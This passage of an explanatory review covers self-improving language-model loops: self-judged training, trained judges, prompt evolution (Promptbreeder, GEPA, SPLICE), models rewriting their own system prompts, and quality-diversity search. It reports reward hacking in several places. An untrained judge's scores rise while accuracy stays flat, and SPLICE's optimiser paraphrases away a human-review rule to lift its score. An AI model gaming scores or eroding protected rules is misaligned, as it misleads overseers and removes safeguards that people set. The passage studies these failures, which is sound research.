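Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. When the judge explained its reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap on GSM8K and MATH rose steadily with pretraining compute. The rise looked roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, though the slope differed between model families, and the absolute gap showed no such trend. Under nearly all judging methods, the smallest models had no positive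 gap. When the researchers varied the generator and judge separately, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Lu and colleagues likewise found that checking helped less on questions of fact. A Sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8% after filtering its own answers, while the models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained essentially nothing.

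Newer evidence complicates the result on facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught open models invented facts and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, though this gap usually disappeared with enough training. GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. However, the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing. The open models also had trouble judging updated facts. After training on a new answer, they produced it but accepted both it and the old one as correct.

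### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Some of the first-round improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judgement.

The models also lost variety. Over the rounds, pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is right, rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more likely to get a question right on the first attempt but less likely to get it right at least once in many attempts. A judge that rejects rare correct answers would have this effect.

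Other work describes self-training as sharpening, meaning that it makes the model's likely answers even more likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it reinforces the mistake.

A loop can also run out of new material without training on its output. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own text for ten rounds. The amount of information that changed per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round increased it again.

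In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, Harvard and Virginia Tech tested how close self-judged training comes to training with an answer key. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Gemma 3 4B judged each of its answers several times, and the loop kept only the answers that a clear enough majority of those judgements accepted or rejected. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Most runs trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

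| Training | Accuracy, all puzzles (%) | Accuracy, 6–8 people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1 | 19.7 |
| Easy then harder puzzles, own verdicts | 44.8 | 20.6 |
| One round, answer key | 46.6 | 21.4 |
| Easy then harder puzzles, answer key | 53.3 | 28.2 |

The improvement transfers to puzzles larger than those in training, but most of it comes in the first round. The later self-judged figures are slightly inflated, because they come from the best of four settings for how large a majority the judge needed. With the worst setting, accuracy after the third round was 40.4%, no better than after the first.

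The answer key mattered most in the last round. When Qi and colleagues used the model's own verdicts for the easy puzzles and the answer key for the harder ones, accuracy was 53.3%, the same as when they used the answer key throughout. When they reversed the order, accuracy was at most 48.0%. A developer with few checked answers might therefore start with self-judged training and save those answers for the end, though this result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

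Larger models can come closer to the results of training with the answer key. In one variant, the model revised rejected answers, and the loop kept a pair only when the judge rejected the first version and accepted the revision. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% this way, compared with 53.6% after one round of training with the answer key. The 1B model did not improve.

Training the 4B model on a broader set of 20,000 general reasoning prompts produced smaller gains: 1.6 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, 2.9 on word problems with tables, and none on GSM8K. Self-training also left pass@32 largely unchanged, which fits the sharpening account.

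### Learning from experience in games

Unlike a puzzle with one right answer, an agent's task involves many decisions whose value may only become clear later. *S³Gym* (2026), led by a team at ByteDance, tests self-improvement in seven text-based games. An agent first explores a game under lenient rules and predicts the score of each of its moves, without seeing the real scores. It then plays a stricter version of the game. The benchmark compares three ways of carrying the experience over: putting the raw history in the prompt, replacing that history with the model's own summary, and training the weights on moves that the agent rated highly.

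Neither summaries nor raw history in the prompt gave consistently better scores. In a chess-like game on a 15-by-15 board, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.53 with summaries and 0.02 with raw history, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with raw history, at 0.55 against 0.21. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 scored 44 with raw history and 33.5 with summaries. A summary can turn experience into general rules but can leave out details that matter in a particular position. Each score in these averages came from only three episodes. The main measure of improvement also counts rises above the starting score but not falls below it, so chance variation alone would look like progress.

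Weight training, applied to Qwen3-8B over 19 updates, gave the most uneven results. In Trust Evolution, a game about cooperating with different opponents, the model's score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and averaged 8.7. In three games it stayed at zero. In Plants vs. Zombies it fell from 23 to 6 at the first update and was exactly 6 at every later one, which suggests that training had reinforced a bad strategy. The experiment trained only this small model's weights and tested histories and summaries only on the seven proprietary models, so it cannot show which method is best for a given model.

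The agents' own scores were one possible source of error. Across 116,117 moves by the proprietary models, the agent's judgement of whether a move had earned points matched the game's score 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies but only 50% in the chess-like game. Agreement was high in some games partly because many moves earn nothing.

### Training the judge with reference answers

If the judge limits self-training, one remedy is to give it better information during training. A program can do part of the judging. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) checks solutions against known answers and also recomputes every arithmetic step. It rejects a solution that gives 9 × 5 as 50, even if the final answer is right, and reports that accuracy keeps rising over several rounds as a result.

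When no program can recompute the reasoning, the judge has to improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* rewards the model when its verdict on a solution matches the answer key. This teaches the model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but not necessarily to find the faulty step. According to Wu and Raghunathan's *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) uses a second model, trained on human annotations, to grade the judge's feedback.

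Wu and Raghunathan avoid the human annotations. A model that cannot find a mistake unaided can often find it when the prompt includes a correct solution, because it only has to compare the attempt with that solution. They therefore use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, while the student's leaves out the reference solution. Training moves the student's probabilities for each possible piece of feedback towards the teacher's, and a second reward favours correct verdicts. After training, the student judges attempts without reference solutions.

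They tested it in a loop of up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision, on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. Final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest questions from a science benchmark, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained judge, but only to 2.1% with an untrained one. Neither rewarding only correct verdicts nor imitating DeepSeek's method with GPT-5.2 as the second model helped much in the mathematics experiments. The untrained judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, a case of reward hacking inside the loop.

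The trained judge can also help train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the feedback loop, rewarding it only if its final answer matched the known one. Its accuracy on first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain.

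Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained judge. Across all the problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work without special training. The trained judge made more difference after 20 rounds of feedback, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it. In both versions, the reward still came from the answer key.

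## Prompts that evolve: Promptbreeder and its successors

Self-training requires access to a model's weights. Prompt evolution keeps the weights fixed and searches for a better instruction to put before every question. In the notation of the first section, the candidate xₜ is now a prompt, and its score depends on the answers a model gives when following it.

An early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), gave a language model questions with their answers and asked what instruction would produce those answers. It then tested the suggested instructions and kept the best. Its developers also tried repeatedly asking for variants of the best instructions, but quality levelled off after about three rounds, so they dropped the repetition. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) attributed this plateau to a loss of variety. Their own search, built at Google DeepMind, keeps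 the prompts varied in several ways and also changes the instructions it uses to rewrite them.

### One tournament

Promptbreeder evolves a population of 50 units, each with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model reasons about a question using the first task-prompt, then reads that reasoning followed by the second task-prompt and gives a final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts and isn't used to answer questions.

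The search consists of many small tournaments:

1. A program draws two units at random.
2. It tests both on 100 questions sampled from a training set with known answers. A unit's fitness is the share it gets right.
3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy.
4. The mutated copy overwrites the loser.

Suppose two of the actual starting prompts, "Generate the answer to a word problem and write it as a number" and "Draw a diagram representing the problem", compete in a tournament on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Say the first gets 62 questions right and the second 48. The winner's mutation-prompt is "How would you help an LLM to follow the instruction?" The program puts this in front of the winning task-prompt, and the model might continue with "List the quantities, work through the steps, and write the result as a number". A copy of the winner with this new task-prompt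 replaces the losing unit, and the original winner stays unchanged. The new prompt may well be worse than its parent, but this will only show up in later tournaments.

With P for the task-prompt, M for the mutation-prompt and + for joining two texts, the rewriting step is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

If M never changed, the search would improve its prompts by a fixed method. Promptbreeder sometimes rewrites the mutation-prompt too:

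M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is another instruction, the hyper-mutation-prompt, and the model immediately applies M′ to the unit's task-prompt. The second equation makes the search self-referential, because the search now changes its own method of making changes. A mutation-prompt has no fitness of its own and survives if the task-prompts in its unit win, so mutation-prompts that tend to produce good task-prompts should spread. The search cannot alter H, which the researchers wrote.

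Rewriting from one parent is one of Promptbreeder's nine mutation operators, which fall into five classes. The program picks an operator at random for each mutation.

| Class | What the model works from | A prompt it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One task-prompt, or just the task description | "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" |
| Estimation of distribution | A list of prompts from the population, or of past champions | "GENOTYPES FOUND IN ASCENDING ORDER OF QUALITY" |
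| Hypermutation | The mutation-prompt, or a new one made from scratch | "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" |
| Lamarckian | A worked solution that reached the right answer | "I gave a friend an instruction and some advice." |
| Crossover and shuffling | Another unit's task-prompt, or new worked examples | None; a program copies the text |

The Lamarckian class is named after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. The model is given successful reasoning and generates an instruction that might have led to it. In another operator, the model is given the population's prompts in order from worst to best and adds one to the list. It tended to write near-copies of the last entry, but Fernando and colleagues got more variety by telling it, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst.

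### What Promptbreeder found

Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations of 25 tournaments each. With Google's PaLM 2-L, the best evolved prompts scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 77.9% for APE's prompt and 60.5% for the best hand-written prompt in the comparison.

The closest competitor was OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which appeared at about the same time and scored 80.2% with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." OPRO uses a single instruction to request new prompts and tests them on a small fixed set of problems. EvoPrompt, also from 2023, starts from a population of hand-written prompts and uses one set of instructions for mutation and crossover. Neither method changes its instructions as it runs.

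On ETHOS, a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts with definitions and criteria scored 89%, while the one-line instruction "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scored 80%. A person could also have written criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from evolution rather than from a fuller prompt.

Other high-scoring prompts are harder to explain. The best GSM8K prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark. For addition and subtraction problems, one of the two evolved prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." Fitness depends only on correct answers, so wording that doesn't affect the score can drift. When units also included worked examples, the examples accounted for most of the performance, and the task-prompts often turned into nonsense.

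To test how much self-reference contributed, Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential parts one at a time in smaller runs, with 10 units and 200 evaluations. Nearly every removal lowered fitness, and the largest loss came from starting with the plain task description instead of varied rewrites of it. The exception was on GSM8K, where removing the randomly chosen initial mutation-prompts raised fitness.

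Hypermutation also had the best record in a full GSM8K run. Making a new mutation-prompt from scratch produced a better task-prompt 42% of the time, compared with 23% for improving an existing mutation-prompt and 12% for direct mutation. But the operator with the 42% rate ignores earlier mutation-prompts, so its success cannot come from accumulated improvement in them. The most successful mutation-prompt of that run, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", differs by one letter from H, which the researchers wrote.

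Lamarckian mutation succeeded least often on GSM8K, at 6%, but it mattered most when the task description was useless. Given only "Solve the Problem" as the description for the hate-speech test, Promptbreeder scored 81.6% with the Lamarckian operator and 64.6% without it. The operator generates prompts from worked solutions that led to right answers, and these solutions contain information about the task that the description lacked.

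That information ultimately comes from the answer key, as does the fitness. The model varies the prompts but does not evaluate them, unlike the models in the previous section that scored their own answers. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their system invents new ways of producing mutants but no new ways of evaluating them.

### GEPA: feedback in words

Promptbreeder also takes a lot of computation. A run made 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations, each of which gave a single score for the answers to 100 questions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each answer in *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto). Their method evolves the prompts of systems that may call a model several times, for instance to search for documents, summarise them and then answer.

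In each round, a program picks a parent prompt from its pool and runs it on three training questions. A language model then reads that prompt, the execution trace (everything the system wrote and did), the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three questions, the program tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

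For questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the written feedback lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet found. The model therefore diagnoses the failure using information from the answer key.

GEPA chooses parents by adapting the idea of MAP-Elites, with validation questions in place of cells. A prompt is eligible if it has the highest score, or ties for it, on at least one question, and no other prompt in the pool scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Prompts that lead on more questions become parents more often. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive because it handles a few hard questions. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always mutating the best prompt.

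Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used to train R1. They applied both to Qwen3 8B, an open model. A rollout is one run of the system on one question, including the scoring.

| Accuracy or score (%) | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
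| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (precise output instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| Rollouts per task | none | 24,000 | 3,936 on average |

With the small commercial model GPT-4.1 Mini, the average rose from 53.0% to 65.2%, and optimising for all six tasks cost $86. MIPROv2, an older optimiser that also selects worked examples, cost $76 and reached 58.7%.

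Most of the gain on Qwen3 8B came from the two document-search tasks, and the differences between the original and evolved prompts may explain why. One module of the HotpotQA system started with the prompt "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." This doesn't mention that a first search has already taken place or that the second should look for missing information. The evolved prompt explains both at length, with examples. Huang and colleagues' objection to *Self-Refine* also applies here, because part of the improvement comes from stating the task properly, and the main comparison includes no prompt written by a careful engineer. The evolved prompts helped less on mathematics, where the task needs little explaining, and reinforcement learning did better on AIME-2025.

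The same search optimizes for whatever the score rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt that still described the task correctly but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This prompt lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder for the answer.

### SPLICE: text that the search may not touch

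A working system prompt usually contains rules that must not change, such as safety instructions or the format that other software expects. Most optimisers treat the whole prompt as editable. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, November 2026), from Amazon Web Services, divides the prompt into blocks and lets the user freeze some of them. In each round, a model notes what worked and what failed in each editable block and proposes several edits. A program scores the resulting prompts on a validation set and keeps the best few, old or new. Places can also be reserved for a candidate from a different parent.

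The SPLICE paper reproduced the set-ups of five earlier papers and compared SPLICE with their published results. SPLICE scored highest on four of seven benchmarks and within half a point of the best method on the other three. On AIME-2025 it scored 64.4% against GEPA's 59.3%, a difference of about one and a half problems on a 30-problem test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert science questions, both scored 68.4%, up from 65.3% for the starting prompt.

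A more informative experiment tested what happens when following a rule lowers the score. The task was to classify the sentiment of film-review snippets, and the prompt included a rule that any snippet mentioning "film" or "movie" must go to a human reviewer. The rule applied to 26% of the snippets. The optimiser's score counted only correct sentiment labels, so obeying the rule reduced it.

| Treatment of the rule | Candidates with the rule changed or deleted (%) | Score the optimiser saw (%) | Test score that counts the rule (%) | Rule obeyed (%) |
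|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| Editable, marked "do not edit" | 72.8 | 58.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| Editable, whole prompt as one block | 88.2 | 59.4 | 41.6 | 0.1 |
| Editable, separate blocks | 98.2 | 59.8 | 41.4 | 0.0 |

This is reward hacking, which the search produced without any instruction to cheat. Every version that could edit the rule scored about 10 points higher on the optimiser's measure but about 17 points lower on the actual task. The instruction not to edit the rule prevented its deletion, but the model paraphrased the rule until it had almost no effect. None of the versions changed the prompt's other protected clauses, and obeying those clauses did not lower the score.

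Freezing the rule's text did not fully preserve its effect either. The model followed the rule 96.5% of the time before optimisation and 66.8% afterwards, presumably because the edited text around the rule pushed the model towards always giving a label.

Even without such a conflict, the optimiser's score can be misleading. In one set of three runs on the same sentiment task, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation set but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on fresh test questions. The search had overfitted to the questions it used for selection.

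That matters for another of SPLICE's results, an evolved prompt for a judge. Across six models, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.555 to 0.674. These figures come from the validation set, so the true gain may be smaller. A better judge would be useful in many of the loops described so far.

On a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH), SPLICE's prompt used 1,452 tokens (word fragments) per question and GEPA's used 1,727, compared with 714 for the original. SPLICE's search also uses more tokens than sampling rewrites. On GPQA-Diamond, picking the best of ten one-off rewrites used about 6% as many tokens as the search and came within 1.3 points of its score, a gap too small for the experiment to resolve. Acharya and colleagues lacked the records to compare the resources used by their search with those used by GEPA's.

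### Models that rewrite their own system prompts

All these searches have an evaluator with known answers. Stroganov (2026) removed this evaluator in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each started with an empty system prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote its own evaluation. It then either adopted the draft or declared that it had converged, which ended the run. The model was told to improve itself in some runs, to make itself happier in others, and given no goal in the rest. The experiment had 54 runs, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

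The choice of model affected when a run stopped more than the goal did. Both Claude models declared convergence in all nine of their runs, after about three rounds on average. GPT-4o did so once. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to 101 rounds without it stopping. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words while its vocabulary kept changing. In round 50, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". By contrast, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run with the happiness goal cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

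Stroganov then checked whether the prompt changes in the improvement runs had helped. For a sample of changes, each model answered its own test questions again under the old and new prompts, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer after the order was swapped.

| Model | Runs that converged (of 9) | Drafts rejected (%) | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
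|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, converged twice and was no longer available for the check.)

The Claude models did best, but mostly because of their first change, which replaced an empty prompt with a written one. In the six comparisons that tested their later changes, two results were better, two were worse and two showed no difference. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the older prompts produced. Across all five models, a self-written prompt beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

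GPT-4o's row is ambiguous. Stroganov takes it to mean that the rewrites changed nothing that mattered. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and its verdict flipped every time the answers switched order, which would also happen if it chose by position alone.

In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never suggested that a difference between two test conversations might be random, and they never repeated a test to check. GPT-4o therefore had no way to detect that its long run had stopped making progress. The Claude models stopped early on equally weak evidence, but they probably lost little, given how little their later changes achieved.

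### What evolved prompts add for current models

Promptbreeder made its gains on a model whose accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of prompt optimiser on two recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6, always comparing the result with the original prompt on the same day. On Qwen3.8-Flash, no optimiser produced a gain larger than the noise. The model solved all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, so no prompt could improve that score. On GPQA-Diamond, GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none.

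Optimisation could also make prompts worse. On a financial analysis task, the original prompt scored 0.67, but three runs of a search that began from a prompt altered by preset rules scored about 0.13.

Yang and Li explain the pattern by arguing that a prompt can fix a misunderstanding about format or procedure, but can't supply knowledge missing from the weights or make room for an answer that hits a length limit. On a hard set of expert questions, GEPA produced a prompt containing correct rules about chemical notation, but the model did no better on new questions. These results rest on few examples, since most of the experiments used only 13 questions to optimise the prompt and 20 to test it.

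The one clear gain came on the financial task with GPT-6, where GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the evolved prompt restated the scoring rubric, which GEPA had pieced together from feedback on failures. Removing that part lowered the score by 0.035, about a quarter of the gain. Yang and Li call restating the rubric gaming the judge, but if users want the summary in the rubric's format, it could equally count as a requirement that the original prompt should have stated. The rest of the gain came from clearer instructions about the calculations and accounting terms.

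SPLICE's largest improvement may have a similar source. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2% on BBH with the original prompt and 92.6% with the evolved one, and two other optimisers reached about 90%. The model was already writing 350 tokens per answer with the original prompt, so it had room to reason, and the low score more likely came from answers in the wrong format.

Prompts that supply missing information about a task should also help other models with that task, and some do. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that optimised prompts often fail to transfer to a different benchmark or model. Edits that made a prompt more complex correlated with worse mathematical reasoning,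 and step-by-step instructions correlated with better logical reasoning, though neither link was tested in a controlled experiment.

An average score can also hide how many answers an evolved prompt changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 optimise prompts for two smaller models and counted the answers that were fixed separately from those that were broken, much as the earlier accounting rule does for self-correction. In five of nine set-ups, the number of answers that switched between right and wrong was at least five times the net change. In one case, the total changed by one question while up to 17 answers switched. Anyone replacing a working prompt with an evolved one should therefore check which answers it breaks, even when the overall score goes up.

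## Collecting varied programs and writing with a model as mutator and judge

GEPA keeps a varied pool of prompts while it searches but returns only one. Sometimes variety is the goal, as when a writer wants twenty different openings for a story or a team needs many kinds of training examples for a new task. Quality-diversity search suits these cases because it returns its whole archive. Most of the language-model versions in this section build on MAP-Elites, the algorithm from the first section that keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid.

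### A few steps on a small grid

Suppose a search for fast robots uses a grid with four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and light or heavy. It starts with one short, light robot that moves at speed 4. In each round, the search mutates the robot from a randomly chosen cell.

| Round | Parent | Offspring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light, speed 4 | Tall, light, speed 1 | Fills an empty cell |
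| 2 | Short, light, speed 4 | Short, light, speed 3 | Discarded, because its cell holds a faster robot |
| 3 | Tall, light, speed 1 | Tall, heavy, speed 5 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Tall, heavy, speed 5 | Short, light, speed 6 | Replaces the robot with speed 4 |

The fastest robot descends from the slow, tall one, which a search for speed alone would have discarded in round 1. Researchers usually report two numbers for such an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here three out of four. The quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the best candidate's fitness in each filled cell, here 6 + 1 + 5 = 12, so it rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one.

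The short, heavy cell may be empty because the search has missed such a robot by chance or because none can exist. Mouret and Clune point out that the program cannot aim for that cell, because it changes a blueprint and measures the robot's height and weight only afterwards. They add that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if the program could choose a cell directly. A program can rarely do that with robots, but it often can with text, because it can ask a language model for a sad limerick, for example.

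### Walking robots written as Python programs

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites. The model had 300 million weights and had learned from edits that programmers had published on GitHub. Given a file and a short description of a change, it wrote the change. The search used only three descriptions, such as "Small change to make_walker function."

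They first checked that such a model mutates code better than chance. They took a short function with up to five bugs and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The model could fix all five because it can make several related changes in one edit.

The main experiment evolved Sodaracers, two-dimensional robots made of point masses joined by springs, some of which oscillate. Each candidate was a Python program that listed the masses and springs. A robot's fitness was the distance it travelled over flat ground in a simulator. Dividing height, width and mass into 12 ranges each gave a grid of 1,728 cells. An external evaluator therefore determined both the quality score and the cell, and the language model only wrote the variations.

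Lehman and colleagues started from four simple hand-written programs, whose robots barely worked. They ran the search three times from each program, with about a million mutations per run, and most runs filled nearly the whole grid. They then trained the model further on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted. The retrained model produced valid code more often and reached a higher QD score, though early tests of another round showed diminishing returns.

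From nine runs with the retrained model, they collected every robot that had entered a grid and had travelled at least half as far as the best robot known for its cell. This gave about 280,000 working examples of a kind of program that the original model had never seen. A stricter cut-off of 80% left 95,000. Nine grids can hold at most 15,552 robots, so at least 94% of the larger set were designs that better ones later replaced. Many were probably closely related, so the number of examples overstates their variety.

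The examples were still good enough to train on. Lehman and colleagues trained a range of new models on them and drew 1,024 programs from each. These samples scored about as well for quality and variety as the same number drawn from the examples. The 2026 paper *DéjàQ* uses the same approach for a different purpose, training a language model on a MAP-Elites archive of varied, solvable questions.

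In the last stage, Lehman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the robot-writing model to design for a given terrain, such as a tunnel or bumpy ground, with distance travelled as the reward. Its robots suited their own terrain and failed on the others, and they usually matched or beat the best of 1,024 samples from the model before this stage. But training was unstable, and the model tended to write a single design for each terrain. The training did not reward variety, and most of the variety that the archive had built up disappeared.

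### Crossover by continuing a list

An ordinary language model can act as a mutation operator without being trained on edits. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) listed a few parents in a prompt and used whatever the model added to the list as offspring. The method works because language models are good at continuing patterns, and it needs no instruction about what to change. In a test with six-digit binary strings, the model needed only three parents to produce new, valid strings reliably. Four parents gave the most new strings, while five led to more exact copies of a parent. Larger models did better on a longer version of the task. The same method evolved sentences, image prompts, Python programs and mathematical formulas. On one formula-fitting problem, a model trained on scientific papers did clearly better than a general one of similar size, so the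 model's training affects which offspring it can produce.

### A model that writes, scores and sorts

A simulator can weigh a robot, but no instrument measures whether a story is closer to romance or to horror. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Herbie Bradley, Andrew Dai and colleagues gave that job to a language model as well. Their method, QDAIF, starts with three hand-written examples and works as follows:

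1. A program picks texts from the archive and lists them in a prompt, and a model with 13 billion weights continues the list with a new text.
2. A second model answers whether the text is a good example of what was asked for. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes the quality score, between 0 and 1.
3. The second model also answers a question about the kind of text, for instance whether an opinion is positive or negative. The probabilities again give a position between 0 and 1, which determines the cell.
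4. The text enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a text with a lower score.

The cells are narrower near 0 and 1 because equal steps in the model's answer did not correspond to equal changes in the text. Bradley and colleagues found that uneven cells better matched the differences people typically perceive.

Bradley and colleagues tried this on opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, sorted by sentiment. They also tried it on short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre (romance to horror), ending (happy to tragic), or both. They compared it with four simpler methods, each of which also produced 2,000 texts per run. One sampled repeatedly from a prompt with the three hand-written examples. Another shuffled the order of those examples. A third added every new text to the pool of examples, and the last kept only the 100 texts with the highest quality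 scores. To make the comparison fair, the judge then sorted the four methods' texts into the same cells.

QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four on every task. The judge that guided QDAIF's search also produced this score, so people needed to check the result. Six co-authors and colleagues rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows averages over three of the tasks.

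| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating (out of 5) | Reader and model agree on kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70 |
| Growing pool, no selection | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73 |
| Selection for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83 |

By human judgement, QDAIF did no better than sampling from a fixed prompt and sorting the results. The test was small, with 15 texts per method and two readers per text. It was also somewhat unfair to QDAIF, because readers saw only five texts from each archive and used three broad categories, so they could not reward it for filling cells that the other methods left empty. The more informative result is that selection on quality alone scored below the fixed prompt on both human measures, even though it used the same judge as QDAIF.

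A further experiment used GPT-4 to write poems, rate them from 1 to 10, and sort them into five forms and five moods. In 200 rounds, QDAIF reached a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without further guidance and 99 for 200 rewrites of a single poem. But it left some cells empty, including limericks. Bradley and colleagues then told GPT-4 which form and mood to aim for in each rewrite. This improved version only matched a method with no evolution, which asked for a new poem of a random form and mood each time, though evolution still helped with an older version of GPT-4. In this experiment, the user can name the cells and the model can write for them on request, a situation in which Mouret and Clune considered MAP-Elites unnecessary. The remaining benefit of evolution is that a new poem can carry over an image or idea from its parent.

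### Where readers and the model disagreed

The judge was fairly reliable at sorting texts by kind. Across the whole study, it agreed with a reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time.

Its quality scores were less reliable, especially at the top of the scale. They rose with human ratings over most of the range, but between 0.995 and 1 a higher score no longer meant a better text. A search that always prefers the higher score will push its archive towards that range. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which some phrasings earned a high score without pleasing readers.

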